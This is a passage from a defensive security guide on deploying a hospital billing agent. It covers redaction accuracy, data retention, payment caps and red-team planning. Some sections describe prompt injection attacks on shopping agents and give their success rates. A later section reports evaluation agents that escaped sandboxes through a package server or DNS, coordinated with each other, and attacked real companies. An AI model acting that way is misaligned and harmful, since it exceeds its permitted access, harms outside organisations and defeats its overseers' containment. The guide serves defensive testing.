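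Hospital staff also use local shorthand. At Texas Children's Hospital, Palacios and colleagues found that models missed building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" because their instructions listed only HIPAA's general categories. Redaction by hand isn't reliable either. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a 2008 study in which 14 clinicians found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers in a set of notes.

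Two other recent studies compared automatic tools. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested a new open-source toolkit against existing ones. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals.

| Study and text | Tool | Identifiers found | Redactions that were correct |
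|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin, nursing notes | Burkin's toolkit, most thorough setting | 98.9% | 54% |
| | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 33% | 59% |
| Burkin, discharge summaries | Burkin's toolkit, most thorough setting | 95.3% | 96% |
| | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 29% | 96% |
| Palacios and colleagues, children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88% |
| | Stanford TiDE, built for clinical notes | 75.9% | About 80% |
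| Kuo and colleagues, X-ray and tissue reports | Microsoft Azure's service | 95.0% | 93% |
| | Clinicians | 98.6% | 97% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study used its own texts and scoring rules. Burkin also developed the winning toolkit, and TiDE ran without the list of patients' known identifiers that it normally uses. But the weak results still matter to a hospital choosing a tool by its label. OpenAI's filter, for example, left about two thirds of the identifiers in the nursing notes.

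A tool can also score lower on a new type of document. In Kuo and colleagues' test, GPT-4's combined score for finding identifiers and avoiding false alarms was 0.949 out of 1 on tissue reports but 0.672 on bone X-ray reports. One small model invented medical history and treatment advice. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect redaction can change clinically relevant facts. A tool that altered an amount in a billing letter could cause a wrong refund.

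The answer keys used for scoring are also incomplete. When an expert checked ten of the cancer notes, Palacios and colleagues had to add 227 identifiers that the original annotators had missed. Measured against the corrected key, the share of identifiers that Claude found in those notes fell from 97% to 85%. Listing the hospital's own abbreviations and buildings in the instructions raised it to 98%. The team had chosen the ten notes with the largest discrepancies and drawn up the list from the same collection, so other hospitals should expect a smaller gain, though such a list takes little effort to write.

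### From a miss rate to exposed letters

Suppose patients send the hospital 200 dispute letters a month, each with ten identifiers, and a tool finds 96% of the identifiers. It misses 80 of the 2,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that the tool finds all ten identifiers in a letter is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. The other 34%, about 67 letters, still contain at least one identifier. With a tool that finds 98.9% of identifiers, about 21 letters still contain one or more.

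Real misses tend to repeat, because a tool that can't detect a local abbreviation will leave it in every letter that contains it. The true number could therefore be well above or below 67.

Many of the details that redaction misses wouldn't identify anyone. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* describes a test on British reports of medicine side effects. Of 71 reports that contained names, 13 still had part of a name after redaction. Experts judged that one of these identified a person directly, two did so indirectly, and ten would not identify anyone. At the same proportion, about 15 of the hospital's 67 letters could identify a patient. That estimate is rough because the sample is small, but 15 is too many to treat redacted letters as anonymous.

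### Synthetic records

Engineers can build and test the agent with synthetic records, which describe invented patients, so a leak at that stage harms nobody. The nightly session still needs real balances.

Synthetic records are safe only if they don't match real patients too closely. Models could identify the people behind Wen and Li's synthetic interviews because the generator had worked from facts about those people. The hospital should invent its test patients from scratch rather than ask a model to rewrite real accounts.

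Tests on synthetic text can also overstate how well a redaction tool works. Burkin found that several tools caught more than 99% of identifiers in a public set of synthetic queries, including one that had caught only 77% in the nursing notes. A hospital should therefore test a redaction tool on a sample of its own letters, inside its own network.

### The model call as a data exit

Even if the sandbox has no network connection, the harness sends the whole message list to the model provider with each model call. If the accounts enter the list after the third of twenty calls, the provider receives them seventeen times. Podala Narasimha counts this as a risk that egress controls can't remove, because the model's address has to be on the allowlist.

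The hospital can reduce what it sends to the provider by keeping the rows out of the conversation. The model needs only the column names and perhaps a few invented rows to write the script. The harness can pass the real rows directly from the database to the sandbox and return only the accounts that don't balance. If there are two, the provider receives two rows instead of forty. The harness also has to filter error messages, because a crashing program often prints the value that caused the problem.

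How long the provider keeps data depends on the features the hospital uses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that data sent through its programming interface is deleted within 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. Customers can arrange zero data retention, but uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them, and a feature that returns answers in a fixed format can leave cached data for up to 24 hours, according to Anthropic. Some of its models require 30-day retention unless the company has authorised an exception. HIT Consultant reports that Anthropic's code-execution sandbox keeps data for up to 30 days and that its batch service, which suits nightly billing, keeps it for 29 days. An engineer could therefore end zero retention for some patient data by switching on one of these features.

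Running a model on the hospital's own hardware avoids sending records to an outside provider. Burkin's toolkit used a model that ran on one workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and took 0.4 seconds per nursing note. The hospital would then have to secure the model server and clear its logs itself. It could also have a local model read the letters and extract claim numbers and amounts, while a stronger hosted model wrote the script. The letters would never leave the building, so anything a redaction tool missed would matter less.

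If the hospital redacts letters before sending them out, a redaction failure must stop the process. Burkin's toolkit returns nothing if any of its detectors fails, so the hospital can't mistake a crash for a finding that the letter has no identifiers.

### Checking results before trusted systems use them

A hijacked script can write anything into its results, so the harness should treat them as it would a letter from a stranger. For the billing agent, a valid result is a list of tokens and refund amounts. The harness can make these checks without a model:

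1. Reject any result that is too long or contains anything besides tokens and amounts.
2. Confirm that each token belongs to one of tonight's accounts.
3. Recalculate each refund from the database. For the knee scan, it must be $80.

Files need more care because a spreadsheet can contain formulas that run when a clerk opens it, and an HTML report can leak data through the images it loads. The harness should accept only plain data from the agent and build the clerk's report itself.

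A program can also search the output for the names and numbers of tonight's patients. Burkin's toolkit includes such a check, which blocks text that still contains a known identifier, but the study didn't test it. A hostile script could evade it by encoding a name, for example as a series of refund amounts. The recalculation would catch this, because the false amounts wouldn't match the database.

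### What stays behind after the session

| Place | What may remain | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox disk | Rows, scripts, results, temporary files | Encrypt it with a key for that session, then destroy the key |
| Snapshot or paused sandbox | Everything in memory and on disk | End patient sessions instead of saving or pausing them |
| Harness and proxy logs | Prompts, queries, error messages | Record tokens in place of patient details |
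| Agent memory | Notes about patients, or instructions from a letter | Review what enters it and keep each tenant's separate |
| Model provider | Messages, uploaded files, cached data | Choose features by their retention and delete files |

It is easy to overlook the records in snapshots, which are saved copies of a virtual machine that let it resume where it stopped. A vendor may also write memory to disk when it pauses an idle sandbox. These copies include rows that the script held only in memory. If the vendor backs up its disks, deleting the snapshot may leave another copy in the backup.

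Leftover data can leak from one session to the next. If a sandbox keeps its files for a month, a single successful attack on the last night could expose every account it handled that month, despite the database's row limits. If several departments share a sandbox, one clerk's session could find the records of another clerk's patients. A hostile letter could also make the agent save a script that a later session runs. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a new sandbox for each session.

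A new sandbox doesn't help if the agent has a lasting memory outside it. Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of every memory entry, reviewing anything that comes from untrusted material, and keeping earlier versions so that operators can restore the memory if it is poisoned. These versions may also contain PHI, so they need a deletion date. The billing agent doesn't need lasting memory because each night's work starts from the database.

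### Deleting the data and checking that it is gone

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives, which often write new data to a different place. Encrypting each session's disk with its own key and destroying the key afterwards is more dependable. Any remaining copies, including those in backups, are then unreadable unless someone has saved the key or a program has copied the data elsewhere in readable form.

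The hospital can test deletion with a canary, a harmless marked record whose reappearance proves a leak:

1. Add an invented patient with an unusual name to the session's input.
2. While the session is running, search the disk, logs and stored files for the name. The search must find it, or an empty result later will mean nothing.
3. End the session and wait until the promised deletion time has passed.
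4. Repeat the search, and look for the name in a new sandbox, in agent memory and in the files stored with the model provider.

A simple search can miss compressed or encoded copies. The hospital also can't search the vendor's physical disks and backups, so for those it needs either the vendor's record of destroying the key or an independent auditor's check.

### Audit logs that hold few patient details

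HIPAA and the payment-card council both call for logs, but a complete log of the billing agent's prompts would become a second patient database, possibly less well protected and kept for longer than the first. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a retention period of six years by default for transcripts of agent sessions on users' own machines, and 30 days for organisations with its HIPAA settings enabled.

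Auditors can answer most questions without seeing the contents of the records. A log can list the time, session, token, fields read, tool called and decision. Burkin's detectors similarly report the position and type of each identifier but never its text, which keeps that text out of the logs. The hospital can keep the list linking tokens to patients in a separate system with stricter access, so that after a breach it can still find out whose records a session opened.

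An investigator may also need to read the letter that hijacked the agent, or the exact query that carried data out, so the hospital could keep full transcripts in an encrypted store for a limited time and preserve the relevant ones when an alarm goes off. Thirty days may be too short. OpenAI didn't notice its agent's June intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal until August, when a 30-day transcript would already have been deleted. Ninety days would have covered that case, but the store would then hold about 3,600 account entries in readable form if each night's transcript contained all forty rows. If the harness sends the model only the accounts that don't balance, two a night, the store would hold about 180.

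## Limiting what an agent can do with money

If the billing agent could send refunds itself, a forged letter could cause it to refund $800 that the hospital doesn't owe. The request would go to the correct payment service with a valid credential, so the microVM, the egress proxy and the database rules would all work as intended without stopping the payment.

A hospital can stop many data leaks by blocking the destination, but it can't stop false refunds this way because they use the same route as genuine ones. A false refund differs only in its payee, amount or reason, so the hospital needs a control that checks those details. Stolen money can sometimes be recovered, unlike a leaked diagnosis.

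### From proposal to payment

The safest design separates proposing a payment from executing it. The agent can draft a refund but has no credential that moves money. The $80 refund for the knee scan would go through these steps:

1. The agent submits the account's token, the amount and a reason code.
2. A service outside the sandbox, which uses no language model, checks the hospital's records. It confirms that the patient paid $200, owed $120 and has not already received the difference.
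3. A clerk approves the refund. For small amounts, a fixed rule could do this instead, while a refund above $500, say, might need a second person.
4. The service sends the approved refund to the payment system, which executes it once and records the result.

The service should lock the proposal before anyone approves it. Otherwise the agent could get approval for $80 and then change the amount to $800.

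The limits also have to be in the service, not in the agent's instructions. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) gives an example of a banking agent whose system prompt forbids transfers above $10,000 without two-factor authentication and requires an identity check above $5,000. These rules are sensible, but putting them in a system prompt does not create an isolation boundary.

### Payees, duplicates and reversals

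A payee allowlist names the accounts that may receive money. The billing agent doesn't need one if the payment service returns money only to the card used for the original payment, because the agent then never chooses a payee. An agent that pays suppliers needs a list, and a person should confirm any change of bank details by contacting the supplier separately. A list can't prevent an unwanted purchase from an approved supplier, such as the renewed subscription in OpenAI's example, but the payment service could do so by requiring a matching purchase order.

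Duplicate payments often start with a lost connection. If the reply to a refund request never arrives, the harness can't tell whether the patient received the $80, and retrying might pay it twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each payment. If the payment system receives the same reference twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again. The checking service should create the reference, since an agent might invent a new one for every attempt. The service should also refuse to refund more than the original $200 in total, even if the requests have different references.

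Delaying a payment is easier than recovering it, which can be slow or impossible depending on the payment method and the recipient. If the service holds approved refunds until the next afternoon, staff have a morning to cancel a suspicious batch, and few patients will mind waiting a day for an $80 refund.

### How much a hijacked agent could take

Suppose the hospital automatically approves refunds of up to $200, and the service accepts 30 an hour. If an attacker gets past the check against the records and staff take two hours to notice, the hospital could lose at most $200 × 30 × 2 = $12,000. A daily cap of $1,000 would reduce the maximum loss to $1,000, which the attacker would reach after five $200 refunds.

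The cap becomes more valuable the longer the theft goes unnoticed:

| Time until someone notices | Without a daily cap | With a $1,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 day | $144,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 days | $4,320,000 | $30,000 |

These figures assume the cap covers any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, an attacker could take $1,000 just before and another $1,000 just after.

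A per-payment limit does little by itself, because an attacker who wants $5,000 can send 25 payments of $200, which takes 50 minutes at 30 payments an hour. Splitting the amount also defeats a rule that sends only large refunds to a clerk. The service therefore has to add up payments across the whole day and all the agent's sessions.

Limits for each payee have a similar weakness. Dakota, a payments company, explains in its documentation that each new payee has its own budget, so adding payees raises the total an agent can spend even if no individual limit changes. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. It also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period when they are due, so an agent can't commit the same money twice.

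Simultaneous requests can get past a cap too. If the hospital has refunded $900 today and two requests for $100 arrive together, the service might check both against the same total and approve both. The service should check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for agents that make purchases. It doesn't fit the billing agent's refunds, but it would suit an agent that orders toner for the billing office. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification from April 2026, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. When the buyer is present, a purchase goes like this:

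1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the toner and its price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen whose software may not use a language model, shows the mandates to the buyer and obtains a signature.
4. The credential provider, which holds the card details, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
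5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to that checkout and takes the payment. Both return signed receipts.

Like a credential proxy, this arrangement keeps card data away from the agent, as PayPal points out. The mandates and receipts also provide evidence if someone disputes the charge.

A buyer who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits these can contain, including allowed payees, an amount range, payment dates and a total budget. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for one purchase, and the other parties check that mandate against the limits. An open mandate for toner alone would not have covered the document-signing subscription.

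Someone has to keep a running total of earlier payments to enforce the budget, because the signature alone doesn't. AP2 also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that verify the mandates should keep their own record. They should also test the units, because the amount limit is defined as a whole number of cents but the example beside the definition is 100.50. If one company's software read a limit in cents as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

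### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, mainly to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that Visa vets each agent and gives it a key for signing its requests to a merchant's website. These requests can also carry payment data. If a malicious product page hijacked an approved agent, the agent's signature would still be genuine.

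Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents special payment tokens in place of card numbers. The tokens can carry controls on individual transactions. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the cardholder authorised, which it developed with Google to work with AP2. Fourez (2026) explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the record shows each party only the details they need. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is also adopting Web Bot Auth, a signature system that identifies agents to websites.

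| Scheme | What it establishes | Spending limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | What the buyer approved, or the limits they set | Payees, amounts, dates and total budget |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which approved agent sent a request | Not its main purpose |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | What the cardholder authorised | Controls attached to the payment token |

The schemes are likely to change. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, as a basis for common specifications. According to *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026), about two dozen firms joined a separate effort in August to standardise authorisation and risk management. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports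 that in September Visa and Mastercard were also working with the payments company Ant International to make their protocols compatible.

### Attacks on shopping agents

AP2's security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and AP2 relies on mandates to limit the damage. Researchers have since tested how well the mandates work.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent, built on the first version of AP2, that was looking for basketball shoes. Hidden instructions in a product description put the attacker's product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the attack. A malicious user who tried to obtain other people's details succeeded in two of ten other trials. The test used one model and one shopping task, so it shows that the attacks are possible but is weak evidence of how often they would work elsewhere.

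In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test on version 0.2, using AP2's sample agent. The malicious text came from a merchant, and the buyer was honest.

| What the agent did | Success rate | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Requested another user's payment details | 90% of 50 attempts | Let the login session, not the agent, determine whose details to fetch |
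| Built a cart that didn't match the merchant's listing | 56% of 50 | Compare the cart with the listing |
| Chose a dearer product because of a false claim | 73.3% of 90 | Ask the buyer to confirm the extra cost |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers reworded the attacks. In the first round, the rates were only 32% and 14%. The agent also ran on small Gemini models. The false claims worked on all 17 Google models in the study, at rates of 23.3% to 73.3%. The rate was 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5.

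The false claims are the most relevant attack for the hospital. They contained no instructions, only false information, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. A forged insurer's statement that inflates a payment could mislead the billing agent in the same way, so the checking service should compare the statement with the money that reached the hospital's bank account.

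Google's consumer assistant rejected such a claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page.

Louck and colleagues also checked AP2's limits against manipulated purchases by 27 models. The payee list stopped all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated charges. But the ceiling let through all 597 purchases with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed. The sample agent for buyers who are present sets no limits, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty. An organisation that builds on this sample should reject any mandate that lacks the limits the organisation requires.

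A limit can also be wrong from the start. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. A malicious merchant claimed the purchase might need authorisation for up to $80, and an automated check accepted this because an update had loosened its instructions. The user then approved a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no payee restriction, so the merchant could charge $80 and every signature would be valid. The researchers propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject any amount above the user's original limit.

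In another demonstration, a fraudster's agent described its own payment as low risk and falsely reported that the cardholder had passed an extra identity check. The companies processing the payment believed these claims because nobody had to sign them. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting such claims only when an authorised source has signed them.

### Banking benchmarks and payment test modes

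Benchmarks for financial agents cover a wider range of attacks. *FinVault* (2026) has 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases, with 107 vulnerabilities, 856 attacks and 107 harmless requests. Even the strongest models it tested had compromise rates above 20%, and defences that detected more attacks also blocked more harmless requests. Agents did particularly badly in insurance, where they have a lot of discretion. The study dates from January, so newer models may do better.

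*FraudBench* (2026) simulates a bank with its own policies and customer accounts, where a fraudster adapts over a long conversation. A request that looks harmless alone may be fraudulent given the earlier messages. *LivePI* (2026) includes an urgent request for an agent to send a small amount of cryptocurrency without the usual confirmation.

*FinVault* judges an attack by changes to the database and audit trail as well as by what the agent wrote. A hospital should do the same, because an agent may claim to have refused a refund that it actually proposed.

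Payment companies usually offer a test mode that uses fake cards and moves no money. It is useful for checking amount limits and duplicate protection. But a simulated payment usually doesn't reach the bank that issued the card, so it can't show whether that bank would block a suspicious run of refunds, how long the money would take to arrive or whether anyone could recall it. Test mode also doesn't include real disputes. The testbed that Aviv and colleagues built similarly doesn't measure effects on card networks or issuing banks.

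Test and live accounts may also have different settings, so a cap that works in one could be missing from the other. The hospital could check this by temporarily lowering its live cap to $3 and trying to send four $1 refunds to its own card, the fourth of which should fail.

### Approval fatigue

If a clerk reviews 30 refunds every working morning and one in a thousand is forged, the clerk would see a forgery about once every 33 working days. With hundreds of genuine refunds to approve in between, it would be hard to keep reading each one carefully.

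Unnecessary confirmation requests make this worse. The rule that Louck and colleagues propose asks buyers to confirm extra spending. It flagged all 68 purchases that the false claims had manipulated, but also 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products. The buyer hadn't stated a budget in any of those 16 cases, but had in the other eight. The researchers didn't measure how carefully people read the requests, and they acknowledge that the rule fails if buyers approve automatically. Even careful reading may not be enough, since the camera buyer approved the $80 ceiling after seeing a plausible explanation.

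Limits work without anyone's attention, so a $1,000 daily cap still applies overnight and when staff are busy. But the cap doesn't block forged refunds that fall within it, so a patient attacker could take up to $1,000 every day.

The hospital therefore needs both, but it can use the clerk's time better. Once the checking service has proved reliable, a rule could approve small refunds that match the hospital's records, within the daily cap. The clerk would review large refunds and any that don't match, on a screen that shows the hospital's own figures instead of the agent's explanation. Someone should also compare the refunds paid with the overpayments on record each day, so that theft below the cap doesn't continue for a month.

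## Planning and running a red-team test

The refund cap, the egress proxy and the database rules protect the hospital only if they are set up correctly. Red-team testers check this by attacking the system with its owners' permission.

### Permission and written scope

The hospital can't authorise the whole test alone, because a billing session uses computers that belong to several companies. The sandbox vendor, the model provider and the payment company must each agree in writing to any testing that touches their systems, and vendors' terms differ on what they permit. The insurer has little reason to agree, so the hospital should build an imitation of the insurer's claims site and test against that instead of the real one.

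The US standards agency NIST (2008) calls the detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test its rules of engagement, and testers agree them before the test starts. For the billing agent, they should state:

- which systems and accounts are in scope, and which are not
- what kinds of attempt the testers may make, and what they must never do, such as change a real patient's record
- the dates and hours of the test, and who will watch it
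- who confirms that the test environment has no route to the outside
- when the test must stop, and whom to call at each organisation
- who can approve a change of scope once the test has begun

The last item comes from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which, according to the security firm Inventive HQ, requires a contact with that authority. Without one, a tester who finds an unexpected route outside working hours has to guess whether they are allowed to follow it.

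The PCI Security Standards Council advises organisations to tell all affected parties the timing and scope of a test, and to run it in a monitored maintenance window. Advance notice makes it harder to learn whether staff would notice a real attack. A hospital, for example, could tell the on-call manager the exact hour and everyone else only the week.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

Written permission covers only the systems it names, but a test can spread to others. Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, during evaluations that asked agents to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. Both companies had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

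OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package server that had it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

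OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through the package server and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a suspicious network scan to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The package server crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the known flaw and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI stopped the evaluation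 only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which agents reached the internet without having to break through any barrier. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left it open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application. Anthropic at first managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

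Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search of the records had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs. It had initially described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

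AISI's *Incident Report* covers the exercise mentioned earlier, in which the testers had allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

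### An outer layer around the test

The hospital's testers will try to defeat the billing agent's controls, so they need a second layer of containment that holds if they succeed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices the company now requires of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model's service, whose keys are kept outside the environment. Someone verifies this before every evaluation. When an agent will try to escape, Anthropic recommends putting its sandbox inside another one.

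The hospital could build a copy of the whole billing system in a separate cloud account with no route to its real network. An outer firewall would allow connections only from the harness, and only to the model provider and the payment company's test mode. The firewall and the egress proxy should use different software and have different administrators, so that a single flaw or mistake can't open both.

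Supporting services need the same care as the sandbox, since OpenAI's agents got out through a package server. The copy should contain no service that can fetch things from the internet for an agent, and it needs current patches. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* for rebuilding the package server without fixing a weeks-old Linux flaw. Green also reports that OpenAI paused some training in September after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The outer layer must therefore block DNS lookups too.

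AISI classifies an evaluation's isolation by the tools the model may use, the protection of the host, and access to the network. The hospital's copy can have strict host and network isolation while giving testers every tool the billing agent has.

The hospital can't put an outer layer around the sandbox vendor's host. If testers want to try escaping from the microVM, the vendor should provide a host with no other customers on it. If the vendor refuses, the hospital has to rely on the vendor's own test results for that boundary.

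NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* warns that a test copy often differs from the real system, which can cause testers to miss vulnerabilities. The hospital should build both systems from the same configuration files, then repeat a few harmless checks on the real one, such as confirming that the proxy refuses a connection to an unlisted site.

### Invented patients and canaries

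NIST recommends using fake personal data when a test could expose real records to people who aren't authorized to see them. The forty accounts in the test should therefore belong to invented patients, with made-up letters and insurers' statements. One patient can be owed $80 for a knee scan, so that the agent has its usual work to do.

Some of this data should act as canaries, like the marked patient in the earlier deletion test. Every canary should be different, because the testers can then tell where a leaked one came from. The billing test needs at least these:

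- an invented patient among the night's forty accounts, whose details should never leave the system
- an invented patient outside the forty, whose details should never enter the session
- a record in a second account at the sandbox vendor, which stands in for another tenant
- a file from the previous night's session
- a fake database key that opens nothing but sets off an alert when anyone tries it

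A search can miss an encoded canary, so testers should treat any unexplained traffic at the outer firewall as a failure, even if nobody can decode it.

The invented insurer must not share a name or web address with a real company, because such a match led one of Anthropic's models to a real target. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for testing.

### Starting from assumed compromise

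The test should assume that a hostile letter has already manipulated the model, so the tester acts in the model's place rather than waiting for it to misbehave. The tester runs hostile code in the vendor's microVM, where the agent's Python script would normally run, and separately submits tool calls to the harness as if the model had written them. The hospital needs both starting points because the script can't reach the patient database or the payment service, but the model can use them through tool calls to the harness.

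Penetration testers have long used a similar method, which NIST calls an insider scenario. They start behind the firewall with an ordinary employee's access and try to gain more.

Suppose somebody has left the egress proxy in audit mode, so it blocks nothing, and the model obeys 0.5% of hostile letters. If the hospital tests the two together with 100 letters, there is a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance that the model obeys none of them. The hospital would then see no data leave and wrongly conclude that the proxy works. A tester who sends the forbidden request straight to the proxy, without using the model, finds the fault on the first attempt.

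For some attempts, the tester should start with even more access, because if the microVM stops every attack, nobody learns whether the controls behind it work. The hospital can give the tester administrator rights inside the microVM and check that the network still blocks everything. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that every security objective needs several independent controls, and only a test like this can show that they are independent.

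### The test matrix

The industry site AI Engineer recommends writing each requirement as an enforceable claim and naming the evidence it needs. "The code runs in a microVM" is a poor requirement to test because it can be true while data leaks. The matrix below follows this recommendation for the billing agent. The computation and data boundaries have more than one row because each covers several claims.

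| Boundary | Claim | Kind of attempt | Evidence of failure | Alert that should fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation: host | The script can't read or change anything on the host | Hostile code in the microVM tries to reach a marked file on a host set aside for the test | The file changes, or its contents appear in the sandbox | Vendor's host monitoring, passed on to the hospital |
| Computation: another tenant | One customer's code can't read another's data | Code in one of the hospital's two vendor accounts looks for the canary in the other | The canary appears in the wrong account | Vendor's alert for access between tenants |
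| Network | Traffic can reach only approved destinations | The tester tries to send a canary to the hospital's own listening server directly, through name lookups and through an allowed service | The server or the DNS log receives data | Proxy or firewall alert that names the session |
| Credentials | The agent can't obtain a password or key | The tester searches the sandbox and asks the cloud metadata service for keys | The tester obtains any working key, or the fake one | Alert when anyone uses the fake key |
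| Data entering | The session can read only the night's accounts and approved columns | A tool call requests another patient or a forbidden column | The canary patient or column appears in the reply | Database alert for refused queries |
| Data leaving | Results and insurer queries contain only approved fields | The tester hides a canary in a result or a query | The canary reaches the clerk's report or the imitation insurer's site | Harness alert for a rejected result or query |
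| Data remaining | A new session contains nothing from an earlier one | The tester searches a new sandbox for the previous night's file | The search finds the file | Failed clean-up check |
| Authority to pay | The agent can propose refunds but can't send them or exceed the limits | The tester tries to pay directly, change an approved amount, repeat a refund and pass the daily cap | The payment company's records show a payment that nobody authorised | Alert to finance staff and the on-call manager |

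The test of whether one tenant can reach another's data must never involve a real customer, so the hospital opens both accounts itself. It should ask the vendor to put them on the same host, because a failed attempt across different hosts is almost no evidence that tenants sharing a host are isolated from each other.

Canaries won't catch everything an agent can learn. In one experiment, AISI blocked a sandbox's external network access, except for internal proxies to language models, and asked the agent inside to explore. The agent identified the organisation and the operator's full name, and worked out part of the cloud set-up and a timeline of the team's research. Some of this came from names in the network settings and security certificates. The hospital's testers should note any similar details an agent can find in their own sandbox, because an attacker could use them to plan the next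 step or write a convincing email to staff.

A blocked attempt that sets off no alert is also a finding, since an attacker who goes unnoticed can keep trying. The testers should record how long each alert takes to reach a person and how long that person takes to act. At 800 bits per second, the DNS rate from the earlier example, an attacker could send out about 900 patient records of 200 bytes each in half an hour. A person who responds within that time can limit the leak, but preventing it requires an automatic block.

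### Positive controls

When an attempt fails, the security control may have stopped it, or the test may have been broken. For example, the tester's listening server may have been switched off, so it would have received nothing even if the proxy had let the traffic through. Testers can distinguish the two cases with a positive control, in which they deliberately weaken a second copy of the system and confirm that the same attempt succeeds there.

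The testers need to introduce a separate weakness for each row of the matrix. For the network row, they can add their listening server to the allowlist. For the database, they can use a login without row limits. They can skip the clean-up for leftovers and remove the daily cap for payments. They should change one thing at a time so that they know which change let the attempt through.

| Weakened copy | Intended configuration | What the testers can conclude |
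|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | The control blocks this attempt |
| Attempt succeeds | Attempt succeeds | The control has failed |
| Attempt fails | Attempt fails | Nothing, until they repair the test |
| Attempt fails | Attempt succeeds | The control has failed, and the copies differ in some unknown way |

The weakened copy should contain only invented data and stay inside the outer layer. The testers should delete it afterwards, because somebody might later use it as the starting point for a real system.

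### SandboxBench

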